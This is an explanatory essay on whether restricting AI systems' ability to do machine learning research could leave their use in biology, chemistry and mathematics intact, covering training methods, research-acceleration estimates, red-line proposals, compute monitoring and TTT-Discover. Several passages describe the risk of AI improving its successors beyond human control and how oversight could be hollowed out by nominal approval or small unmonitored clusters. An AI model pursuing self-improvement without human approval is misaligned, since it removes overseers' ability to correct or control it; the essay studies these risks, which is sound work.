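# Whether limits on machine learning research ability can spare AI for other sciences

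## What a limit on machine learning research would restrict

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programmers fit a program to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. The general-purpose AI systems of 2026 are all built with it, and they have begun to do research in biology, chemistry, physics and machine learning itself. Some proposals would stop these systems from advancing machine learning but leave them free to work in the other sciences. The concern is that an AI that improves AI could set off a feedback loop that people might not be able to control. Governments have expressed both aims. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned of systems that could build themselves without human control. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also lists AI "built for science and medicine" among the things Burnham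 wants nations to agree on.

Suppose a cancer laboratory asks an AI to design an experiment, and the AI does it well. It chooses which of forty pairs of drugs to try on a line of tumour cells, at what doses, and against what controls. It would be difficult for the AI's developer or a government to prevent the same AI from designing a better training method for AI.

### How developers train a language model

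A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start random. A training program feeds the network text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its error, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the true next token. The loss is near zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0.

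The program then uses calculus to find which way a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and moves every weight a little in that direction. Each weight w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the average loss over a batch of text and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts, programming and much of the scientific literature, because all of this helps it predict text.

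Researchers call this stage pretraining. In the next stage, post-training, they show the model examples of good answers, reward answers that people prefer, and give it problems whose results can be checked, such as writing code that must pass a test. This training adjusts the weights to make successful answers more likely. Running the finished model, called inference, needs far less hardware than training it.

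Nothing in this procedure sorts knowledge by science. One set of weights serves the question about tumour cells and a question about learning rates.

### What machine learning researchers do

Machine learning researchers work on improving that procedure, and almost every step of it can be improved. They might change the layout of the network, the mix of texts, the rewards in post-training or the code that spreads the work over thousands of chips. Suppose a researcher thinks the learning rate should fall faster towards the end of training. They write the change, train one small model with it and one without, and compare the losses. They then have to judge whether the gain is real and whether it will hold in a model a thousand times larger. Researchers also spend a lot of the day finding out why something crashed.

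*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides AI development into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking the next idea). Big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Anthropic says most progress between them is incremental, as developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

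AI systems already do much of this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as real-world training speed-ups. The exercise is also a scorable task, meaning a research problem in which a computer can give each proposed solution a number. Such problems suit an AI that can try thousands of variants.

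In a second, more open-ended experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an AI safety problem, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

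People kept their advantage longest in judging what to try next. Anthropic asked Claude models to suggest a next step at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on a detour. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time, according to another Claude that could see how the session ended. At 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. AI has taken on more of the work since that spring. By November 2026, it led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, with people only supervising, according to a letter to the prime minister from the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's testing body for advanced AI. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports that the share was below 1% in February.

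A limit would target machine learning research ability, which is how well an AI system can find new methods that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. This ability covers the whole process, from the idea to the tested result.

### The feedback argument

An AI that is very good at machine learning research can help build its successor. If the successor is better at this research, the generation after that arrives sooner or turns out better, and the cycle continues. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 uses the term recursive self-improvement for the point at which this cycle needs no human. One worry is speed, since capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons could arrive before anyone has tested the safeguards against them. Another is that the more of the work AI systems do, the more each generation shapes the next. The institute adds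 that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The strength of the loop depends on how much extra research labour speeds up progress. Cotra (2026) estimates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on the computing power spent on training multiplied by the efficiency of the method, so the growth rates of the two add up. If each had supplied half of past progress, doubling the overall pace through better methods alone would require methods to improve three times as fast. (Cotra allows for a range of two to three.) Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour times computing power. Then, with no extra computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Easy ideas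 also run out sooner when the search goes faster, so Cotra guesses that doubling the overall pace would take about ten times the labour.

METR, an outside evaluator given access to internal data, estimated how much Anthropic's AI research has sped up in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the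 80%.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, from June 2026, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa objected that a rising share of AI-written code shows a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". His objection is a fair reply to figures about code, but a weaker one to METR's estimate of how fast the models themselves improve. That estimate, however, relies on tasks with clear answers and may not hold for messier work.

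### Two statements of the concern

The best-known red line comes from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The ban includes creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities". A broader version has since circulated, under which no AI should improve itself or other AI systems without that approval and assistance.

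The difference between the wordings matters to the cancer laboratory. An AI that tunes a small program for counting tumour cells in microscope images is improving another AI system, so the wider wording covers it. The Beijing wording probably does not, because the cell counter is far less capable than the AI that tuned it. Both versions allow AI to do machine learning research if a human approves it and takes part, but what would count as meaningful approval is unsettled. One person signing off the plans of several thousand agents every morning might comply with the rule as written without serving its purpose.

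In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power and monitor the data centres that could carry them out. Any such threshold becomes less effective as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls 3-fold to 60-fold each year, so a government that wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months would have to restrict some research as well.

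Limiting machine learning research looks hard but feasible while humans do it. Few people can advance the frontier, inspectors could interview them regularly, and a secret state programme would struggle to recruit the best of them without anyone noticing. Once AI systems can do the research, restrictions on human researchers become far less effective. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models fit in about a terabyte, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A model able to automate AI research could therefore keep producing better methods through inference alone, on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

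Barnett would like the restrictions to be narrow and aimed at research that raises general AI capabilities, so that people keep as much of the benefit of safer AI as possible. *The Closing Window* does not define their exact scope, which the cancer laboratory would need to know.

### Where a limit can act

A developer can limit what a model learns through data filtering, which leaves material on a subject out of the training data. Other techniques try to remove a subject from a model that has already learned it. Ideally, the result would be a model that knows pharmacology but knows nothing about learning rates. But modern biology uses the same statistics and programming found in machine learning papers.

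A developer can build a single-science system instead of restricting a general model. Such a system is an AI built or trained for one field, such as a model that predicts protein structures. A program that outputs only the positions of atoms cannot propose a training method. Barnett's regime could allow these systems, since it would permit training runs with small budgets or in narrow, safe domains if monitoring can confirm what the chips are doing.

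Another option is to leave the general model intact and control which requests it answers. A safety classifier, a smaller automated system, flags requests or answers on a restricted subject, and the developer then refuses them or sends them to a less capable model. Anthropic's restriction on Claude Fable 5 is of this kind. In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic was barring others from using its top model for frontier research while continuing to do so itself (quoted in Willison, 2026). A limit that applies only to customers does little about a feedback loop inside the company.

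Finally, the law can set which purposes are permissible, regardless of what the model can do. Barnett's regime builds on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that would restrict research in this way. Such a law may contain an application exemption, a clause that permits AI work for a specific use, such as drug discovery, while banning general advances in AI. Someone then has to decide whether a given project qualifies, and there is little agreement to guide that decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project to write guidance for developers and governments, starts from the observation that people broadly agree on the risk but have no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

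These measures can work together, and the law in particular depends on the others, because an inspector who cannot tell a drug-discovery run from a general one cannot enforce the exemption.

### Three senses of "spared"

Sparing other sciences may mean that the AI keeps its ability in them, that scientists can still use that ability, or that scientific progress does not slow. A limit can meet one of these standards without meeting another.

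Ability is the easiest of these to test, because researchers can give a model the same biology problems before and after the limit. It is most at risk from changes to training. Anthropic expects that future systems capable of automating AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science, though this has not yet been measured. If that is right, and if the transfer also runs the other way, removing skill at machine learning may remove some skill at designing cancer experiments.

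Blocking requests does not change a model's weights, so the model keeps its full ability, but users may lose some access to it. A classifier may well flag a biologist's request for help in training a network to recognise tumour cells, because it is a request for help with machine learning. If the rules permit such work, the flag is a false positive, but the biologist still gets no answer. A company might also lift the block for a few approved laboratories, and then ability and access would both look fine at a large cancer centre and poor at a provincial university.

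The effect on the pace of science is the hardest to judge because it depends on the baseline. Barnett's regime would let people keep running existing AI systems that are not catastrophically dangerous. The laboratory could therefore keep using its AI and would lose nothing compared with the science of 2026, but it might lose a great deal compared with a future of steadily better models. Anthropic, which has an interest in selling such models, thinks that even capabilities frozen at their mid-2026 level would bring major changes as more people put them to use. It also points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the AI.

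The same delays can reduce how much a limit slows other sciences. If a weakened model takes a week instead of an hour to design an equally good experiment, and the experiment then needs three months of cell growth, the laboratory finishes only about a week later despite the model's lost ability.

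## Research steps that machine learning shares with other sciences

It would be easy to limit AI's machine learning research ability without affecting other sciences if the two kinds of work required different skills. Following one project of each kind through the research loop helps show how much the skills differ. The loop is the cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, analysing the data and choosing the next step.

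The first project tests a new training method. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI agents that do language model research, includes the sample hypothesis that adding back-translated text to a model's training examples will improve the model's performance on some task. Back-translation means translating a sentence into another language and back, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning. The closest real system is The AI Scientist. Yamada, Lange and colleagues built it to take machine learning projects from the idea to a finished paper, and describe it in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026).

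The second project, which is entirely real, looks for a drug against dry age-related macular degeneration, the main cause of blindness in rich countries. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) assigned a system of language-model agents, also called Robin, to work on the disease, and people did the laboratory work.

### The two projects step by step

Both projects start with reading. Robin turned the name of a disease into a list of questions and read 151 papers to suggest ten mechanisms behind the disease. It then read about 400 papers on its top-ranked mechanism and on existing treatments. According to *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), reading on this scale took Robin about half an hour and would have taken people an estimated 294 hours. The AI Scientist searches a database of published papers and drops any idea that is too similar to an existing one.

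Both projects require finding the relevant papers, working out what each one tested and noticing what nobody has tried, but they draw on different background knowledge. Robin's first good lead came from a single paper, in which a compound called Y-27632 helped sluggish retinal cells from human donors clear debris. Recognizing a possible treatment in that result takes some knowledge of cell biology. A machine learning researcher needs to know, for example, that a gain on a small model may vanish in a large one.

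To choose a hypothesis, Robin had a language model compare the ten mechanisms two at a time and ranked them by their wins. The winning idea was to help the retina's support cells engulf and digest debris (phagocytosis). Robin ranked 30 existing drugs in the same way. Google's Co-Scientist, a general-purpose system, uses similar tournaments, including for research goals in mathematics and physics. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues tested it mainly in biomedicine (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026). On 11 biomedical problems, experts slightly preferred its proposals to those of three ordinary language models. Its average rank was 2.36, while four equally good systems would average 2.5.

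Comparing ideas in pairs also works in machine learning. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The procedure carries over from one field to the other, but the judge must know the field to tell a plausible idea from a silly one.

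The next step is a controlled experiment. To test the training method, a researcher trains one model with the back-translated text and one without. A careful researcher also trains a third model with the same amount of extra ordinary text, because any gain might otherwise come from having more data. To test the drug, the laboratory treats some cells with the compound and others with only the solvent that carries it. In both cases, the control should differ from the test case in only one respect, and spotting a second difference is the same skill in both fields.

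Controls go wrong in different ways, though. Biologists can't fill two dishes with identical cells the way machine learning researchers can start two training runs from identical weights. Experiments also depend on which materials are at hand. The team fed the cells fluorescent beads, which were available, instead of the photoreceptor fragments in Robin's proposal. Robin's experimental plans were outlines that a trained biologist had to turn into a protocol.

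In the machine learning project, the code is the experiment. The AI Scientist writes a first working version, tunes its settings, runs the main tests and then removes components one at a time to see which mattered. In the drug project, most of the code comes after the experiment, when Robin's analysis agent, Finch, writes a program to process the measurements. Both projects need much the same programming skill, and this may be the clearest overlap between them. *OpenScientist* describes a system for biomedical research that runs on Claude Code, a general programming agent. The system's developers connected the agent to a public collection of add-on skills for biomedical subjects and tools.

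The two projects differ more in how experiments are run. A survey table in *The more you automate, the less you see* lists several computer-science systems, including The AI Scientist, as carrying out their own experiments, but not Robin. Running machine learning experiments also takes particular practical skills. As Chan and colleagues point out, researchers have to spread large training runs over many machines and watch them for signs of failure, sometimes stepping in by rule of thumb. Cell biologists don't need these skills but need others, such as keeping cells alive.

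Both sets of results are noisy. If the model with back-translated text does 1% better, the researcher repeats the training with different random starting weights and checks whether the gap is larger than the variation between repeats. The biologist repeats the treatment in several dishes and uses nearly the same statistics. But the biologist's measurements need sorting first. Robin's experiment used flow cytometry, which measures the fluorescence of cells one by one, and an analyst has to decide which signals come from debris, clumps or dead cells. Experts disagree about these decisions, and Finch's also vary from run to run, so Robin can launch ten independent analyses and look for a consensus.

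Even with that precaution, Finch's analysis found that a glaucoma drug called ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results indicate that the drug works in the dish, but the estimated effects differ about fourfold. Statistical skill alone was evidently not enough, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Finch relies heavily on instructions written by experts in the field.

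The last step is to use the results so far to decide which experiment would be most useful next. After the first round of drugs, Robin recommended measuring which genes Y-27632 switches on. This showed a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells and a possible new drug target. Robin then proposed more drugs, and ripasudil was among the ten that the team tested. The AI Scientist keeps the best version of its code from each stage and branches out from it. However, a small training run may take an hour of computing, so a researcher can easily test a doubtful idea, while a round of cell experiments takes up people and materials for much longer.

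The weaknesses overlap as well. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers by The AI Scientist to a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and one scored high enough to get in. They list naive ideas, code that does not implement the idea and a lack of rigour among the system's common failings, all of which would spoil a drug study too. Newer models probably have fewer of these failings, and a model that stops making such mistakes in one field should make fewer in the other. This is an inference from the similarity of the steps, and correlations between models' test scores in different fields test it more directly.

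### How TTT-Discover works

Researchers can also take one AI method and apply it to several fields with as few changes as possible. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, did this in January 2026 with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training the model while it works on a single problem. (TTT stands for test-time training.)

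The user describes the problem in text and supplies a program that gives each proposed solution a numerical reward. If the task is to make code run fast, the reward is proportional to one divided by the running time. If the task is to prove that a quantity lies below some limit, the reward is proportional to one divided by that limit. A solution that fails the checks gets zero. In this framework, a discovery is any solution with a higher reward than the best known solution.

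The model reads the description and an earlier solution, reasons in writing and produces new code. This code is itself the new solution in the programming tasks, while in the mathematical tasks the computer runs it to build the solution. The scoring program then calculates the reward, and the attempt goes into a buffer of past attempts from which later ones can start.

Starting from the best solution every time would be a mistake, because a mediocre one sometimes leads further. TTT-Discover therefore gives each stored solution s a priority:

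Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Here Q(s) is the highest reward reached so far by starting from s, or the reward of s itself if the search has not yet started there. P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the buffer. T is the number of times the search has used any starting point, n(s) is the number of times it has used s or a descendant of s, and c sets the weight of exploration. After 99 starts, the fraction equals 10 for a solution the search has never used and 1 for one it has used nine times. The search therefore starts most often from good solutions, but a solution gains priority the longer it goes unused.

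Each round takes eight starting points and makes 64 attempts from each. Then the method trains the model on these 512 attempts. Earlier systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve left out this step and searched with a model whose weights stayed fixed. The training tries to increase

J(θ) = E_s [ log E_a [ e^(β(s) · R(s, a)) ] ]

where θ stands for the model's weights, s for a starting point chosen by the rule above, a for an attempt that the model makes from s, and E for an average. In words: take all the attempts from one starting point, raise e to the power of each reward times β, average the results, take the logarithm, and then average over starting points. Because the exponential grows so fast, the best attempts dominate the average. A larger β strengthens the effect.

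Suppose four attempts score 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares each score with the mean of 2.5, so it makes both the third and fourth attempts more likely. The new objective gives each attempt with score R a weight, e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR) over all four, and training favours attempts with weights above 1. With β = 2, the weights are about 0.01, 0.06, 0.47 and 3.46, so training favours only the best attempt. This suits discovery, where thousands of poor answers do no harm if one answer beats everything known.

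A few lucky attempts can destabilise the training if β is too large early on, and the model barely learns from the small improvements that remain if β is too small later. TTT-Discover therefore sets β separately for each starting point, raising it until the weights on the attempts become uneven by a fixed amount. A penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from its original state. The model's own weights then change in small steps, as in any other training, but in the direction that should increase J. After 50 rounds and 25,600 attempts, the search returns the best solution it found, at a cost of about $500 per run.

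### One method in four fields

Yuksekgonul and colleagues kept nearly all settings the same across fields. The table compares their results with the best human results and with those of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, made without the buffer or the training.

| Task | Measure | Best human result | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | upper bound, lower is better | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
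| TriMul kernel on an A100 chip | microseconds, lower is better | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 39 | points, higher is better | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Denoising of single-cell data (blood cells) | score, higher is better | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

These gains vary in importance. Erdős' problem, from 1955, involves splitting the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size and counting, for every k, the pairs with one number from each set whose difference is k. In any split, some difference must occur often. The problem is to find the smallest possible count for the most common difference, as a share of n, when n is large. The answer is above 0.379005. TTT-Discover lowered the upper bound by only about 0.01%, but this was 16 times AlphaEvolve's earlier improvement on the best human result. By March 2026, Together AI's *erdos minimum overlap* (2026) listed a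 new upper bound of 0.380871.

The contest win is less substantial, because the margin was only 65 points out of 567,000 and the search started from an AI-written program that would already have placed fifth. In a second contest, on planning production in a factory-like game, TTT-Discover started from scratch and beat every human entry.

The biology task uses data from a technique that counts the molecules in each cell that show which genes are active. The technique misses many molecules, so a denoising program estimates the missing counts. TTT-Discover started from the code of MAGIC, a standard denoising program, and developed its version using pancreas data. The table gives its score on blood cells. On a third dataset it scored 0.73, where the baseline was again 0.64. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, called the change simple and sensible but cautioned that better scores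 on such metrics may not bring better biological insight. Training the model added little here, since a search with the open-source program OpenEvolve, which kept the model's weights fixed, had already reached 0.70 on the blood cells.

Training made the TriMul kernel much faster. With the buffer but no training, the best version took 2,061 microseconds on an H100 chip, slower than the best human version at 1,371. With both the buffer and training, it took 1,203 in the same test. On a related problem about inequalities, however, TTT-Discover fell short of AlphaEvolve's bound, and in packing circles into a square it only matched the best known results.

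### A kernel that belongs to two fields

A kernel is a small program that does one calculation on a graphics chip, the kind of chip used to train and run neural networks. TriMul, short for triangular matrix multiplication, comes from protein-structure models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it as a core part of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. To update the entry for the pair (i, j), TriMul goes through each amino acid k and combines the entries for (i, k) and (j, k), which are the other two sides of a triangle with corners i, j and k. Updating the whole table takes about eight times as much arithmetic for a protein twice as long.

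The winning kernel gained its speed by cutting traffic to and from the chip's memory. The model merged many small steps that were each reading and writing the same data, and passed the big multiplication to an existing library at reduced numerical precision. Reviewers from GPU Mode, the community that ran the contest, found the strategy similar to that of the best human entry but better executed. They warned that the lower precision could cause trouble in full-scale use.

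Merging steps to save memory traffic is also a standard way of speeding up language models. TriMul therefore has a biological purpose, but the work involved is AI engineering. A comment at the top of the winning code for the H100 chip mentions AlphaFold-3, but the code itself performs ordinary neural-network arithmetic. An inspector who read only the arithmetic would have trouble telling which science it served. An application exemption that allowed the project for the sake of protein research would also allow practice at making AI cheaper to run.

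Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried a kernel used in language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry. On one test machine, its kernel took 1,669 microseconds, while the best human entry took 1,654. TTT-Discover had beaten people at the protein kernel, but the different results are weak evidence of a difference between fields, because the model practised on one make of chip and the contest measured speed on another.

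### What changes from field to field

To move TTT-Discover from number theory to cell biology, a user replaces the description, the starting solution and the scoring program. The selection rule and the objective stay the same. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) presents EinsteinArena, a platform created so that AI agents could build on each other's partial results. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), James Zou, one of the senior researchers on TTT-Discover, similarly explained that this kind of arena works for kernels once compiling, testing and timing the code replace the mathematical check. Google's ERA system also uses a score to search for better scientific software.

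An improvement to the search can help several fields at once. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) added a curiosity reward, which gives the model a bonus for some unusual choices whose effects a small second network failed to predict. With Qwen3 models of different sizes, average results improved on five of six mathematical problems and on single-cell denoising, where the score improved by up to 10.8%. CURIO is machine learning research by any definition, since it is a new way to train a model. One of its first results was a better tool for biologists, which a strict limit on such work would have prevented.

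Banning only further training would leave much of the search intact. OpenEvolve involves no training, and *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tests a version of TTT-Discover in which the weights stay fixed and a memory evolves instead.

All four of the original tasks, however, run entirely on a computer and can be scored. TTT-Discover also needs graded rewards, because pass-or-fail results give the search too little guidance. So the evidence for a field-independent method covers only the parts of each science that people can turn into a program with a score. In biology, that includes denoising a dataset but not finding out whether a drug helps a patient.

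### When the result comes from the physical world

Physical experiments can produce scores too. A chemist can measure how much product a reaction yields. *A Process-Centric Survey of AI for Scientific Discovery Through the EXHYTE Framework* describes Chemist-X, a system that picks reaction conditions, runs the reactions in an automated laboratory and learns from the yield. Another system suggests additives for solar cells, and researchers have to build complete cells to test them. But each score takes time and materials to obtain.

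*Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine* describes a robot that, in 2022, searched for better ways to grow retinal cells from stem cells. It tried 143 sets of conditions in 111 days and improved the cells' pigmentation score by 88%. At that pace, the 25,600 attempts of one TTT-Discover run would take more than 54 years. More robots would shorten this, but even one round of 512 attempts would be a large laboratory project. Jedlička describes a robotic chemist that used data from only 100 automated experiments to find a good five-metal catalyst.

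With so few attempts, the AI has to choose well from the start. Robin's team tested five treatments in the first round and ten in the second before settling on ripasudil. Co-Scientist similarly suggested drugs and drug combinations that killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and targets for treating liver scarring that were supported by tests in small lab-grown livers. It also proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, which matched the researchers' own then-unpublished finding. In each case, the AI contributed mainly reading and reasoning, while scientists chose the goal and checked the result in the laboratory.

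*Nature* published both studies on 19 May 2026. Nature Asia notes that treatments based on Robin's findings would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. A few AI-assisted drugs have reached clinical trials. Jedlička reports that the drug company Recursion, which combines AI models with robotic laboratories, has a candidate in early trials (phases 1b and 2) for an inherited disease that fills the gut with precancerous polyps. Recursion's platform helped to find the candidate. The trial can go only as fast as patients enrol and their polyps grow or shrink, and researchers cannot return a patient to the same starting point to test a different dose.

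Astronomers have even less control, because they cannot repeat a supernova with one condition changed. A good deal of their skill therefore goes into deciding what to observe and working out what their telescopes would have missed. An AI can write the analysis code in an afternoon, but it may still have to wait for a clear night to get new observations.

A limit on rapid automated search would spare slow laboratory science, but it would also restrict single-cell analysis and much of mathematics, which are on the fast side of this divide. It would also miss the slow experiments in machine learning. No company can train a frontier model 25,600 times to see which version is best, so researchers have to judge from a few small runs which idea deserves a large one, much as a biologist picks ten drugs out of thirty.

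## Whether ability in different fields rises together

If machine learning research and cancer research draw on the same skills, models that are good at one should tend to be good at the other. Researchers can check a version of this prediction with published test scores. Models that do well on one test usually do well on nearly all of them. Researchers call this pattern a general factor, meaning that a single statistical dimension accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. The pattern is well established, but it is less clear whether it prevents a developer from holding back one ability on purpose.

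### How to find a general factor

The calculation starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Because tests use different scales, the researcher standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every test then has a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests is the average product of their standardised scores. It is 1 if the scores rise together along a straight line, about 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other, and −1 if one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

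The correlations between all pairs of tests form a square table, R. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. Its weights v satisfy

R v = λ v

where the squares of the weights add up to 1 and λ, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the weighted sum. This equation has as many solutions as there are tests. The eigenvalues add up to the number of tests, because each test contributes a variance of 1. The first component's share of the variance is therefore the largest eigenvalue divided by the number of tests.

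If two tests have correlation r, the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix are 1 + r and 1 − r. If r is 0.8, the first component explains 1.8 / 2 = 90% of the variance. But it would explain 50% even if the tests were uncorrelated, so the share is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tests. For p tests with the same correlation r between every pair, the share is (1 + (p − 1) · r) / p.

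*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this to a July 2026 leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which gives every model the same tests in the same way. Zhu left out two of fourteen candidate tests because too few models had taken them. The remaining twelve include graduate-level science questions, banking tasks and coding, and 96 model configurations had scores on all of them (one model at two reasoning settings counts as two configurations). The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, so the first component explains 9.53 / 12 = 79.4% of the variance. As a rough check, the average rank correlation between the tests was 0.79, which gives an estimated largest eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69, close to the actual value.

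Random numbers also produce some eigenvalues above 1, so Zhu compared the results with random tables of the same size. In 95% of those tables, the largest eigenvalue was below 1.79 and the second largest below 1.57. The second eigenvalue in the real data was 0.91, so by this comparison the twelve tests measure one dimension.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar pattern in the scores of 156 models on ten tests, with one factor explaining 75% of the variance. They also took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so their result is only partly independent confirmation.

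Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores from companies' technical reports and other published sources. Among the nineteen models that had taken all five main tests, the first component explained 90% of the variance in scores (an eigenvalue of 4.50). In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically explains 40–60%.

Krakauer also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. Coding is close to machine learning research and general knowledge is close to what a biologist needs, but this result is weak evidence that the two rise separately. MMLU-Pro is not one of the five tests behind the 90%, and only nine models had scores on all six. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. MMLU-Pro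 is also a newer test that early models never took, and recent models may all do too well on HumanEval for their scores to differ much.

### The effect of time and size

A good part of the general factor comes from progress over time. A model from 2023 is worse than a model from 2026 at chemistry, coding and almost everything else, so a table that contains both will show high correlations even if the subjects are unrelated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, with 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for tests from the same category. It warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

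To remove the trend, a researcher fits a line to each test's scores by release date and keeps only each model's distance from the line. A model then counts as good at chemistry only if it beats what was normal when it came out. This correction lowered Krakauer's 90% to 77%. Zhu applied it to a slightly different measure, which counts only the variance that the tests have in common, and the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That drop is very uncertain, since the data are compatible both with no drop and with one of about 33 percentage points.

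Larger models also tend to do better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor in the scores was probably a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, correcting for size in those data lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

The correlations that remain after these corrections are substantial. A model that beats others of its age or size at one subject will probably beat them at other subjects too. This does not prove that the subjects depend on each other, because a company with more money and better data than its rivals can be ahead in every subject.

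### A second dimension

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to describe each of 179 models with a single number. They predicted a model's score on a test as

σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, α sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The predictions were good on most of the 38 tests, but some errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

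Ho and colleagues point to a fuller analysis of nearly the same data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In that analysis, the first component explained only about half the variance, perhaps because the tests were more varied and included video, computer games and operating a desktop computer. The second component separated models that were good at long tasks on a computer from models better at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models were at one end, which gave "Claudiness" its name, and five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, were at the other. This second component was only borderline significant by the usual comparison with random data.

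Anthropic seems to have produced this profile deliberately, by concentrating on coding. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models were still better at software engineering than their overall score implied, but that their shortfall in mathematics might be narrowing. The shortfall was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

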